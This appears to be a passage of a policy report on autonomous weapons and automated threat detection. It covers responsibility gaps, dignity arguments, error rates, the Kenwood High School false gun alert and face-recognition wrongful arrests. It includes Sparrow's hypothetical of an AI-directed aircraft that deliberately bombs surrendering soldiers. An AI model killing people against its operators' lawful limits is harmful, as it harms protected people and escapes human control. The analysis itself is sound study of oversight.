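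Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France wanted limits on time, space and objectives, and an operator who could monitor the weapon's reliability and in some situations switch it off. Russia accepted similar limits but wanted each state to choose its own. Austria insisted on control during both development and engagement. Ireland suggested that a weapon on the open sea might need less direct control than one in a city.

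### Decisions made too early

Human Rights Watch (2025) replied to the chair that people should exercise control at the time of an attack, not long before. Whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on who is nearby and what the attack would achieve, and both can change quickly. Suppose an officer sets the gate gun's limits on 1 March, when the army has closed the road to civilians. On 20 March a flood blocks the other road to the hospital, and ambulances start passing the gate. The gun still operates within the limits that the officer chose for a road closed to civilians.

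The ICRC partly agrees. It holds that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions, because attackers must also do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

One reply is that soldiers always decide before a weapon takes effect. For example, a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres. But the people who launch it have chosen a particular target, while the officer at the gate has chosen only a description of a target. A second reply is that a recent human decision may still rest on outdated information, as the approval of the Minab strike apparently did.

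A better approach is to restrict the system to cases where the relevant facts rarely change. An enemy warship will almost certainly still be a warship in six hours, and a mortar shell cannot become a civilian object. The limit on target types and the exclusion of civilians both help restrict the system to such cases. The ICRC still expects some difficulties, because the user will not know exactly what the weapon will strike or what else it will damage.

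Commanders can also make the authorisation expire. If the gate gun locked itself every twelve hours until an officer had checked the road and renewed the authorisation, the officer would probably learn about the ambulances. This would not help a father who speeds towards the base with a sick child, because he reaches the gate within nine seconds of appearing. No limit set at dusk can distinguish him from an attacker in the same kind of car. The replies are therefore convincing for a gun that shoots down mortar shells over an empty field, but much less so for one that fires at cars on a public road.

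### What makes a limit effective

A limit protects people only if its designers foresaw the place where the army uses the system. If they set a speed limit for a straight desert road, the system may treat every car coming down a steep hill as an attacker. The system must also be unable to loosen the limit itself. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 2025, would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during use.

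Tests also have to match that place. To be 95% confident that the gun would fire on fewer than one harmless car in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 harmless approaches without a mistake. If they carry out all 3,000 in dry weather with army drivers, the result is weak evidence of how the gun would respond to farmers driving in fog. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected when negotiators deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. By August the ICRC was urging governments to keep similar wording in a later draft.

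Someone also has to be able to stop the system in time. As Human Rights Watch pointed out, the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to use it. If a machine gun fires ten rounds a second and a guard takes two seconds to press the button after the first shot, the gun will have fired 20 rounds. The guard needs to see that the system has labelled a target hostile, and have a chance to cancel the label, before the gun fires. The ICRC argues that the rules on precautions may sometimes oblige an army to choose a weapon that allows this over a faster one that does not.

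A limit also has to hold when its own users want to loosen it, and Lavender's threshold reportedly did not. A steel stop that prevents the gun from turning towards a village is harder to remove than a line on a software map. Human Rights Watch recalls that supporters of cluster munitions said armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, and that states then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. Similarly, in 1996 governments required fences, monitoring and limits on how long landmines could stay active, but a year later most of them decided that this was not enough for mines triggered by people and banned those mines.

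Records let investigators check whether a limit held. For each shot, the gate gun's log should contain the sensor data, the software version, the limits in force, and the name of anyone who had changed them. It should also cover the cars that the gun did not fire on, because near misses, such as a driver who came within one kilometre an hour of the threshold, are also evidence. Investigators could then see how often officers had extended the gun's hours and whether the guard had ever had time to use the stop button.

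## Arguments for and against requiring human control

Suppose the automated gun at the base gate kills a father who was driving a sick child to the base hospital. According to the log, the gun stayed within all its limits and the guard had no time to press the stop button. People who want the law to require human control argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for this death, and that being shot by a machine wronged the father in a way that being shot by a guard would not have. Their opponents argue that a good machine would kill fewer people like him than frightened guards do, and that some attacks happen too fast for anyone to judge.

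### Matthias and the learning machine

A responsibility gap is a harm for which, some argue, no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the decision. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, whose paper *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the premise that people can fairly be held responsible for a result only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer transfers this control to the user through the operating manual. If a candle burns down a house, we blame the person who lit it, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

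A person can be responsible for a risk without knowing whom it will harm. A driver who closes her eyes for ten seconds cannot know whom she will hit, but we still hold her responsible for the collision. An officer who switches on an automated gate gun, knowing that it will fire on about a hundred harmless drivers a year, is responsible in much the same way.

Matthias next argues that a machine breaks this arrangement if it keeps learning after it leaves the factory. He imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve, so more careful programming would not remove them.

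This premise holds for some machines, but the gate gun has a fixed speed limit, and an army can stop a learned classifier from changing before deploying it. The classifier may remain opaque, but testers can measure its error rate. Matthias replies that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, does not rule out a mistake and so does not settle who is responsible for one. But it does show what the person who deployed the system knew, which is often enough for a charge of negligence. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers.

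Matthias's last premise is that society cannot do without learning machines. His examples are lifts, planetary exploration and a program that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no senior pathologist. The premise is much weaker for weapons, since governments have given up weapons before. Matthias wanted law and moral practice to adapt and did not call for any bans. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

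### Sparrow's war crime with no criminal

The philosopher Robert Sparrow used the same gap to argue against the weapons themselves. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft directed by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The software has made no mistake about the facts, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial for the bombing.

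Sparrow starts from the premise that a just war requires someone to be able to answer for the deaths in it. He argues that an army that cannot meet this requirement treats its enemies like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that the rule would be too strict if it covered every death, because wars always include accidents, so he applies it to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

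Sparrow then argues that the programmers would not be responsible. They may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong target, and an autonomous machine will make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, as children do after leaving home. But he also notes that such a warning passes responsibility to whoever sends the weapon into battle anyway.

We usually hold commanders responsible for the harm their weapons cause. This includes harm from stray artillery shells, because an officer who fires artillery accepts that risk. Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence what the machine does but don't determine it. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make their own choices but can't be held fully responsible for them.

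Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion to Sparrow's from the example of child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them, and Kony and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings that followed. Simpson and Müller argue that giving a lethal task to someone who is not competent to do it is negligent, like giving a learner driver the car keys and staying at home, and that the same would be true of a nearly autonomous machine. Wood rejects Sparrow's premise that the machine chooses. He holds that present and foreseeable systems are not agents and execute processes without deciding anything, so their results are attributable to the people who set the limits.

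The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow argues that we can punish only something that can suffer, and that a machine whose suffering mattered would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would achieve nothing. Few people dispute that existing systems cannot be punished.

Sparrow's conclusion is also narrower than later uses of it suggest. He wrote that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that can go astray, and that commanders are responsible for those. A gun that compares a car's speed with a threshold is the same kind of weapon, so on Sparrow's account the officer at the gate is responsible for the father's death.

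### Whom a court could convict

A person may be morally responsible without having committed a crime. Human Rights Watch (2015) examined the doctrine of command responsibility, under which superiors are liable if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. A machine cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to prevent or punish. Programmers and manufacturers would mostly escape liability as well, because they might neither intend nor foresee what the weapon did.

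A prosecutor could instead charge the commander for switching the weapon on. In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who knew that ambulances had begun to use the road and left the weapon on might be reckless in this sense, but one who had no reason to expect ambulances would not be. In the second case, the criminal law would leave the death unpunished, as it would if a careful guard had made an honest mistake.

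In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* also shields a military contractor from liability if it built equipment to reasonably precise specifications approved by the government and warned of the dangers it knew about. A victim's family may therefore be unable to sue the gun's manufacturer even if the design was poor.

A state can compensate victims even when no individual is held to account. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable for compensation when it breaks the rules. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those the Vincennes had killed, without admitting liability, and no court tried any of the crew. Whether compensation satisfies Sparrow's premise depends on whether the relatives also get an explanation.

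Simpson and Müller divide the duties in advance, as societies do for bridges. A regulator sets the "tolerance level", the reliability the system must achieve. Engineers must build to that level, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions it assumes. If the gate gun fails because an engineer used a cheap radar, the engineer is to blame. If it fails because an officer installed it on a steep hill, where nobody had tested it, the officer is to blame. The public authorities are to blame if the regulator never set a tolerance level.

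Simpson and Müller accept that this leaves a smaller gap. A bridge may collapse in a once-in-300-years flood without anyone having done wrong by building it to withstand only lesser floods. Similarly, if a weapon that attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants were morally permissible, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. They compare this to a malaria drug that makes one patient in a thousand hallucinate. The manufacturer may owe that patient compensation even if it was not wrong to sell the drug. The comparison fits the father at the gate less well, because he never chose to take the risk.

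Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps are always bad. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. John Danaher, of the University of Galway, argued in 2022 that people facing tragic choices may sometimes do well to hand them to a machine, because we tend to blame whoever has to make such a choice too harshly. That may be kind to a doctor who has one ventilator and two patients. But a commander who buys an automated gun to avoid blame has a different motive, and fear of blame is one of the few things that might make the commander check the road.

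### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame somebody who had limited control over an automated system's behaviour. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them, and she coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this misattribution of responsibility. EPIC, a network of ethnographers who work in industry, explains the name in a description of one of her teaching sessions. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

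In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classed her first as a vehicle, then as a bicycle and as an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier path, so it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

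Vasquez was partly at fault. The investigators found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the journey and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. But they criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency, which was predictable in a job that consisted of waiting for something to go wrong.

The guard has less than four and a half seconds to stop the gate gun, which is a worse position than Vasquez was in. If the gun kills the father, the army can truthfully say that a trained person was supervising it and did not press the button. This is a reason to be wary of badly written rules on human control as well as of automation. If an army can satisfy a rule just by putting somebody in the gatehouse, the rule protects the army from blame without making the driver any safer. If the guard could not have prevented the death in the time available,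 whoever designed the job is responsible.

### Dignity and death by machine

Suppose now that somebody does accept responsibility, and the army pays the father's family. Some critics hold that the gun has still wronged him.

The philosopher Peter Asaro bases this claim on the right to life. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argues that a killing is arbitrary unless somebody has judged it justified. In his view, only people can make that judgement, because it requires interpreting the law and the situation and weighing the value of the life at stake. He concludes that individuals and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force without a human judging that force legitimate "in each and every case".

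But an officer who sets the gun's speed limit has also made a judgement, and could argue that the killing is therefore not arbitrary. Asaro's conclusion depends on the last five words of his sentence, which are the hardest part to defend because soldiers often attack groups whose members nobody has considered individually.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the United Nations expert on extrajudicial killings, put more weight on the victim's position. His 2013 report to the Human Rights Council called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Shaking the Foundations*). Heyns (2017) grants that people remain in a "wider" decision-making loop, since somebody activates the weapon. But on-board computers then determine whom to attack and when. In his view, this reduces a person to a set of data, processed by something that cannot understand what death is,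 and leaves the victim no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC still use versions of this argument.

Landmines seem to support the dignity objection. A mine cannot grasp the value of anything, and Sparrow wrote that nobody who lays one takes responsibility for deciding who dies. But most people object to mines because they kill farmers and children years after a war. A hypothetical mine that detonates only under enemy soldiers and dissolves after a day would separate the two objections. Someone who still finds this mine wrong in a way that a rifle is not probably does care about dignity itself. They would then also have to object to anti-tank mines, which are just as unable to grasp the value of the crews they kill and which most armies regard as ordinary weapons.

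Artillery is a harder case for Asaro and Heyns's argument from dignity. A gunner fires at a wood 15 kilometres away because radar has traced mortar shells to it. He never sees the men there and does not know whether one of them has just decided to surrender. If dignity required somebody to consider each victim, it would forbid this attack. Defenders of the argument can reply that a person has at least decided to attack these men, now, for a reason that applies to them. This reply is plausible, and it rules out a gun that runs unattended from dusk to dawn. But it relies much less on the value of an individual life, and it is close to requiring that a person decide on each attack.

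Finally, suppose a guard shoots the father by mistake after seeing only a red frame on a screen. The guard understands what a life is worth, but this didn't help the father because nothing on the screen engaged that understanding. A guard who shot him out of hatred would have understood it too, and would have insulted him more deeply than any machine could. But a human guard can hold fire out of doubt or pity, and can tell the family afterwards what happened. The dignity argument therefore supports giving the guard time and information, but not having a guard who presses the button whenever the frame appears.

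In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reviewed the claims that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity, along with philosophers' criticisms of those claims. She concluded that these weapons do offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons do too, and that opponents should not rely on this argument alone. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow considered the respect due to an enemy. He allowed that what a weapon expresses depends partly on convention, so using autonomous weapons could become less disrespectful as people got used to them.

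### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he pointed to a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property needlessly. He argued that fear, anger and revenge contribute to such conduct, and that a machine has none of them. It also does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for certainty before acting. It might also avoid the tendency to fit new facts to a first impression, which he thought contributed to the Vincennes disaster. Arkin did not claim that existing robots could obey the law better than soldiers. He thought a ban premature and favoured a moratorium until they could.

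The premise about self-protection applies only to machines that protect nobody else. If the gate gun holds fire until the threat is certain, the people queuing at the barrier bear the risk. Removing fear also doesn't require removing people from the decision. A guard who operates the gun by video from a bunker a kilometre away is in no danger from the car and can wait calmly before deciding whether to fire. Arkin's point about fear is good evidence for moving soldiers out of danger, but weaker evidence for removing them from the decision.

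Simpson and Müller would permit an army to use autonomous weapons only if enemy civilians then faced a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an entirely human army, and only if that risk were as low as technology allows. To show why lowering the total number of deaths is not enough, they use an example from the philosopher James Lenman and add a case of their own, in which 20 million people each face a one-in-500,000 chance of dying.

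| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than Policy E, but it makes the risk to a million people five times as high, and those people could reasonably object. Policy G leaves nobody worse off than before, although half the population gains more than the other half. Simpson and Müller think that accurate autonomous weapons would resemble Policy G, because the soldiers of the army using them would leave the battlefield and face no risk, while the enemy's civilians would face less risk than they do now.

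The test concerns the risk from military operations as a whole, so a weapon with a lower error rate per attack would not automatically pass. If a new weapon halves the share of attacks that wrongly kill civilians, but the army attacks three times as often because attacking has become cheap and safe, the number of wrongful deaths rises by half.

Measuring even the error rate would require many observations. Suppose guards wrongly open fire on one harmless car in 1,000 and the gun on one in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of confirming that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 47,000 harmless approaches for each. They could collect these without killing anyone by running the gun unloaded beside the guards and recording when it would have fired. Both would have to face the same traffic and have the same orders. The guards should also be rested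 and have the best equipment available, because otherwise the gun might do better only because they were tired or poorly equipped. Even then, data from a quiet gate would reveal little about how either would perform during an attack. Noel Sharkey, the computer scientist who ranked the levels of control, doubts that machines would do better, and nobody has published a comparison of this kind from a real war.

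If the gun passed, Simpson and Müller would see no need for a person to approve each shot, as long as regulators, engineers and commanders had done their part. The duty Asaro describes would still require that approval. Whether that duty should prevail surely depends on how many more people the guards would kill than the gun. If guards would kill ten harmless drivers a year and the gun nine, one might accept an extra death for the sake of human judgement. If the figures were 100 and one, it would be hard to explain to the families of the 99 additional victims why the guards were kept.

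But the second half of the test, that risk be as low as technology allows, still requires a guard if a guard and the software together do better than the software alone. For example, an army could allow only the guard to start firing but let the software veto the shot. Harmless drivers would then die only when both were wrong. More attackers would get through, so the case for this arrangement is strongest where a barrier can stop the car.

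### Speed and the adversary's weapons

Armies conclude that they must let some systems fire by themselves because some threats arrive before a person can form a judgement, and people die if those threats aren't stopped. Sparrow acknowledged the strength of this argument in 2007. He expected requiring human approval to solve the problem only until air combat became too fast for it. He added that an enemy could jam the radio link to a human overseer.

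Most critics of autonomous weapons are willing to let machines shoot down missiles and shells, which have no lives to value and cannot surrender. The danger is mistaking an aircraft with people aboard for a missile, as a Patriot crew did in 2003.

The reasons for responding automatically rarely apply when the target is a person. A man running at five metres a second takes 40 seconds to reach a gate 200 metres away, which gives a guard time to shout, look again and raise a barrier. People who attack quickly have usually fired something, and a defence can stop the projectile without attacking them. If a rocket flies towards a base, the interceptor may have to launch automatically. The rocket's crew will still be in the area a minute later, and an officer can use that minute to find out whether they fired from the roof of an occupied block of flats.

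The car falls between these cases because it is as fast as a threat that justifies automation, but as hard to judge as a person, since there is a person in it. Slowing the traffic with concrete blocks would resolve this problem better than a faster gun or a guard willing to take more risk.

Another version of the speed argument is based on what the enemy does. Sparrow predicted that once one country could field weapons without human oversight, all the others would have a powerful incentive to follow. Suppose two armies would both be better off if neither automated than if both did, but each would gain by automating alone and lose by being the only one that did not. Each then has a reason to automate regardless of what the other does, so both automate and end up worse off than if neither had.

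Competition with an enemy explains why armies build automated weapons, but it does not justify every such weapon. The people an automated gun might hit by mistake did not choose the enemy's weapons, and an army still has duties to civilians even if its opponent neglects them. An enemy's swarm of autonomous drones is a good reason to build an automatic defence against drones, but not to let a gun select people as targets.

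In response to the claim that others will build autonomous weapons anyway, Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which many states joined although some of their rivals did not. They add that states find it easier to forgo a weapon before they depend on it. The precedent has weakened since they wrote, because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. A ban on autonomy would also be harder to check than a ban on mines, because inspectors can find a minefield but may be unable to tell by examining a gun whether its software needs a person's approval to fire.

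### What people in nine countries think

Campaigners claim that public opinion has some legal weight here, because the Martens clause, an old provision of the law of war, refers to the dictates of the public conscience. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides recent evidence of public opinion from an online survey of 9,000 adults. The polling company Ipsos ran it between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sample leaves out people who do not use the internet, and people in countries such as Ukraine, Russia and Israel.

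Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three non-lethal and three lethal, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). One non-lethal use was analysing satellite images to find supply routes. The least popular use in all nine countries was a lethal one, an AI-controlled defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The table gives average ratings for four of these countries, along with average agreement, also out of 7, that machines should never decide on life and death without human control.

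| | Analyse satellite images | Suggest attacks during combat | Destroy enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |

The autonomous system scored below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would put the British score above it. Between about a quarter and a third of respondents in these four countries did not rate that system.

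The last two columns are hard to reconcile, because people agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions alone but rated a machine that does so near the middle. Across all six uses, this principled opposition was almost unrelated to support, whereas people who thought AI good for society were much more favourable. For the autonomous system, principled opposition did lower support, but belief in AI's benefits mattered about four times as much. People who worried more about AI's risks were also somewhat more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a dangerous technology that others are developing.

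The wording probably raised support for the autonomous system. The question called it a defence system, which Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge is a milder test than asking about an offensive weapon. It also described the targets as "enemy units", so respondents were rating a system that was assumed to identify hostile targets correctly.

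## Automated threat detection by police, schools and border agencies

Suppose the army leaves the base and a hospital moves in. The hospital keeps the camera and radar at the gate but replaces the gun with an automatic call to the police. When the next car speeds towards the barrier, the system places the call, and six minutes later officers arrive with their guns drawn, knowing only that someone has reported a hostile vehicle.

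These officers deal with people whom the law presumes innocent. A soldier may attack an enemy fighter for belonging to the enemy's forces, but a police officer needs a reason specific to the person. In the United States, an officer must have "reasonable suspicion", based on specific facts, to stop someone, and "probable cause", a higher standard, to make an arrest. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man at a bus stop was carrying a gun. He was, but the Supreme Court held the search unlawful because the officers had no grounds to think the caller reliable. Unlike with an anonymous caller, police can measure how often a camera's alerts are right. Where most are false, as is likely in schools, officers have less reason to trust the next one.

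Officers sent to a scene can check a reported threat before using force, but what they have heard on the way affects what they see. In November 2014, a man phoned the police in Cleveland, Ohio, about somebody pointing a gun at people in a park. He said the gun was probably fake and the person holding it was probably a juvenile. Neither remark reached the officers, and one of them shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with a toy gun, within about two seconds of arriving. No software was involved, but people passing on an automated alert can leave out its qualifications in the same way.

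### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Baltimore County, Maryland, has used Omnilert's gun-detection software in its schools since 2023. When the software flags a possible gun, Omnilert's own reviewers look at the image and may forward it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that safety staff in the central office should then validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Other staff receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

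At about 6.30 pm on 20 October, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three other students were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. Allen had a bag of crisps. Shortly before 7.04 pm, Omnilert's software flagged the object in his hand. The alert gave a 90% probability of a gun, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), and Omnilert's reviewers approved it. Allen later saw the image and said it looked like a bag of crisps, but a company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the object still looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it was not one.

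The alert went out at 7.04 to five people in the school system and ten in the police department. By 7.06, the school system's head of safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant had reviewed and cancelled it. The software sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, which draws on the students' legal complaint.

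The school's principal had opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation message, according to The Baltimore Banner. At 7.17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because school hours were over. The complaint says that she sent him a screenshot, which he forwarded, and that officers set out at 7.21.

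The first officer arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". At least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees and handcuffed them. The complaint says they searched all four, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that they searched one. About three minutes after detaining the students, the officers noticed a crisp packet in a bin and worked out what had happened, according to PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school*.

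The staff who cancelled the alert were right, and they did so 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. But cancelling it only changed a record in Omnilert's system, while the officers were responding to a telephone call. One of the three reviewers was a police sergeant, so the police department had the correct answer before it sent anyone. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved. Similarly, a receptionist at the hospital gate who saw a sick child in the car could cancel the alarm on her screen, and the police could still arrive.

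The alert was also described with more certainty as people passed it on. The software produced a score, and the principal later told parents that somebody "may have had" a weapon, but the officers were responding to a report of a person with one. The score itself was doubtful evidence. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so if alerts typically score around 90%, the score cannot be the probability that someone has a gun.

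The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. That is only about one per camera every two years, based on the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted. But if each alert reached 15 people, as the one at Kenwood did, staff and police would receive 180 messages a day about false alarms. Even if the reader of only one message in 10,000 missed the cancellation and called for help, officers would respond to a cancelled alert about every eight weeks.

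Omnilert and the county's school superintendent both said the system had worked as intended. That is true if the system ends where safety staff cancel an alert. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling* quotes the company as saying that its involvement ended at that point. What happened after the cancellation harmed the students. On 17 November 2026 they sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. No court has ruled on their allegations.

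Engel says the principal overrode the cancellation. The school system says she did not know about the cancellation, and the inspector general's account supports this, though it relies partly on what she told investigators. The remedy depends on which version is correct. If she missed the message, the school system needs a better way to deliver it, but if she overrode the cancellation, there must be a rule on whether a principal may do so.

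Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software responds to objects and movement and does not consider race. But software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, and only error rates for each group could show whether this software does. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

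### Connecting the check to the response

The school system responded mainly with reminders and retraining. The inspector general recommended training staff twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Investigators could not confirm the original training because nobody supplied attendance records.

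Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Baltimore Banner that principals are not security experts and that his district had seen no false positives. The two counties' records are hard to compare without knowing how many cameras and alerts each district has, but sending alerts to fewer people removes some ways for a cancelled alert to reach the police.

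The students' lawyers go further in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, proposing that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert. Unlike training, a link to dispatch would have worked even though the principal missed the message. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but at Kenwood nothing outside the company's own software enforced that.

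If the police had to wait for a validated alert, people could die in a long attack during the review, which took up to two minutes at Kenwood. The police could instead set out immediately and turn back if staff cancel the alert, provided that a cancellation reliably reaches the cars. This would waste some journeys but give the reviewers control over the part of the response that is dangerous to students.

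### Arrests after face-recognition matches

The students at Kenwood were free within minutes because an empty hand or a crisp packet is easy to recognise, but a mistaken face-recognition match can go uncorrected for months. An investigator submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software ranks the most similar faces in a collection of driving-licence or arrest photographs. It can return a convincing lookalike even when the suspect is not in the collection. Many police departments therefore call the result a lead, which officers must support with other evidence before making an arrest.

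In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Software matched the security video to an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. The police showed his picture and five others to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and she chose his. Williams had not been at the shop, but officers arrested him outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

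The software picked Williams because he resembled the thief on the video, and the contractor picked him for the same reason, so her choice was not the independent evidence it appeared to be. Suppose the odds that a man in this position is guilty are 1 to 10. Suppose also that witnesses choose a guilty suspect from a line-up 50% of the time, and an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to the culprit 5% of the time. A witness's choice would then multiply the odds of guilt by ten, making them even. But if witnesses choose an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the choice multiplies the odds by only 1.25, making them 1 to 8. An officer who overlooks the resemblance would think the chance of guilt was 50% when it was about 11%.

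The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face-recognition match. It found that basic police work, such as checking alibis, could probably have cleared all eight. The newspaper also examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people identified by the software despite having no independent evidence linking them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

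Two more cases have emerged since then, bringing the count to at least ten. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about 20 centimetres taller than the man a victim had described. That July, officers arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee over a bank fraud in North Dakota, and she spent more than five months in custody before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee when the fraud took place. The true number may be much higher, because police often do not tell defendants that they used face recognition. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches the police ran and how many led to correct arrests.

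Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in a 2024 settlement and agreed to stop making arrests based only on a face-recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. The second restriction matters more, because it stops police from treating a witness's choice of a lookalike as confirmation of the face-recognition match.

Live face recognition can be much more accurate when officers compare a small watchlist with people in front of them. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. These are the force's own figures, but they suggest false alerts can be rare when the watchlist is short and the cameras are good. Officers must still be willing to believe evidence that a match is wrong. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson after a false match and, by his account, kept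 asking for his fingerprints after he had shown them identification.

### Armed police robots

On 7 July 2016, a gunman in Dallas, Texas, killed five police officers and then took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, the police attached about half a kilogram of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

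Dallas was a case of remote force, where people decide and a machine carries the weapon. Officers identified the gunman and decided to attack him, and one of them steered the robot. At Kenwood, software was the first to flag a threat, and people carried the weapons. Either arrangement can fail without the other, so a ban on armed robots would have prevented the Dallas killing but changed nothing at Kenwood.

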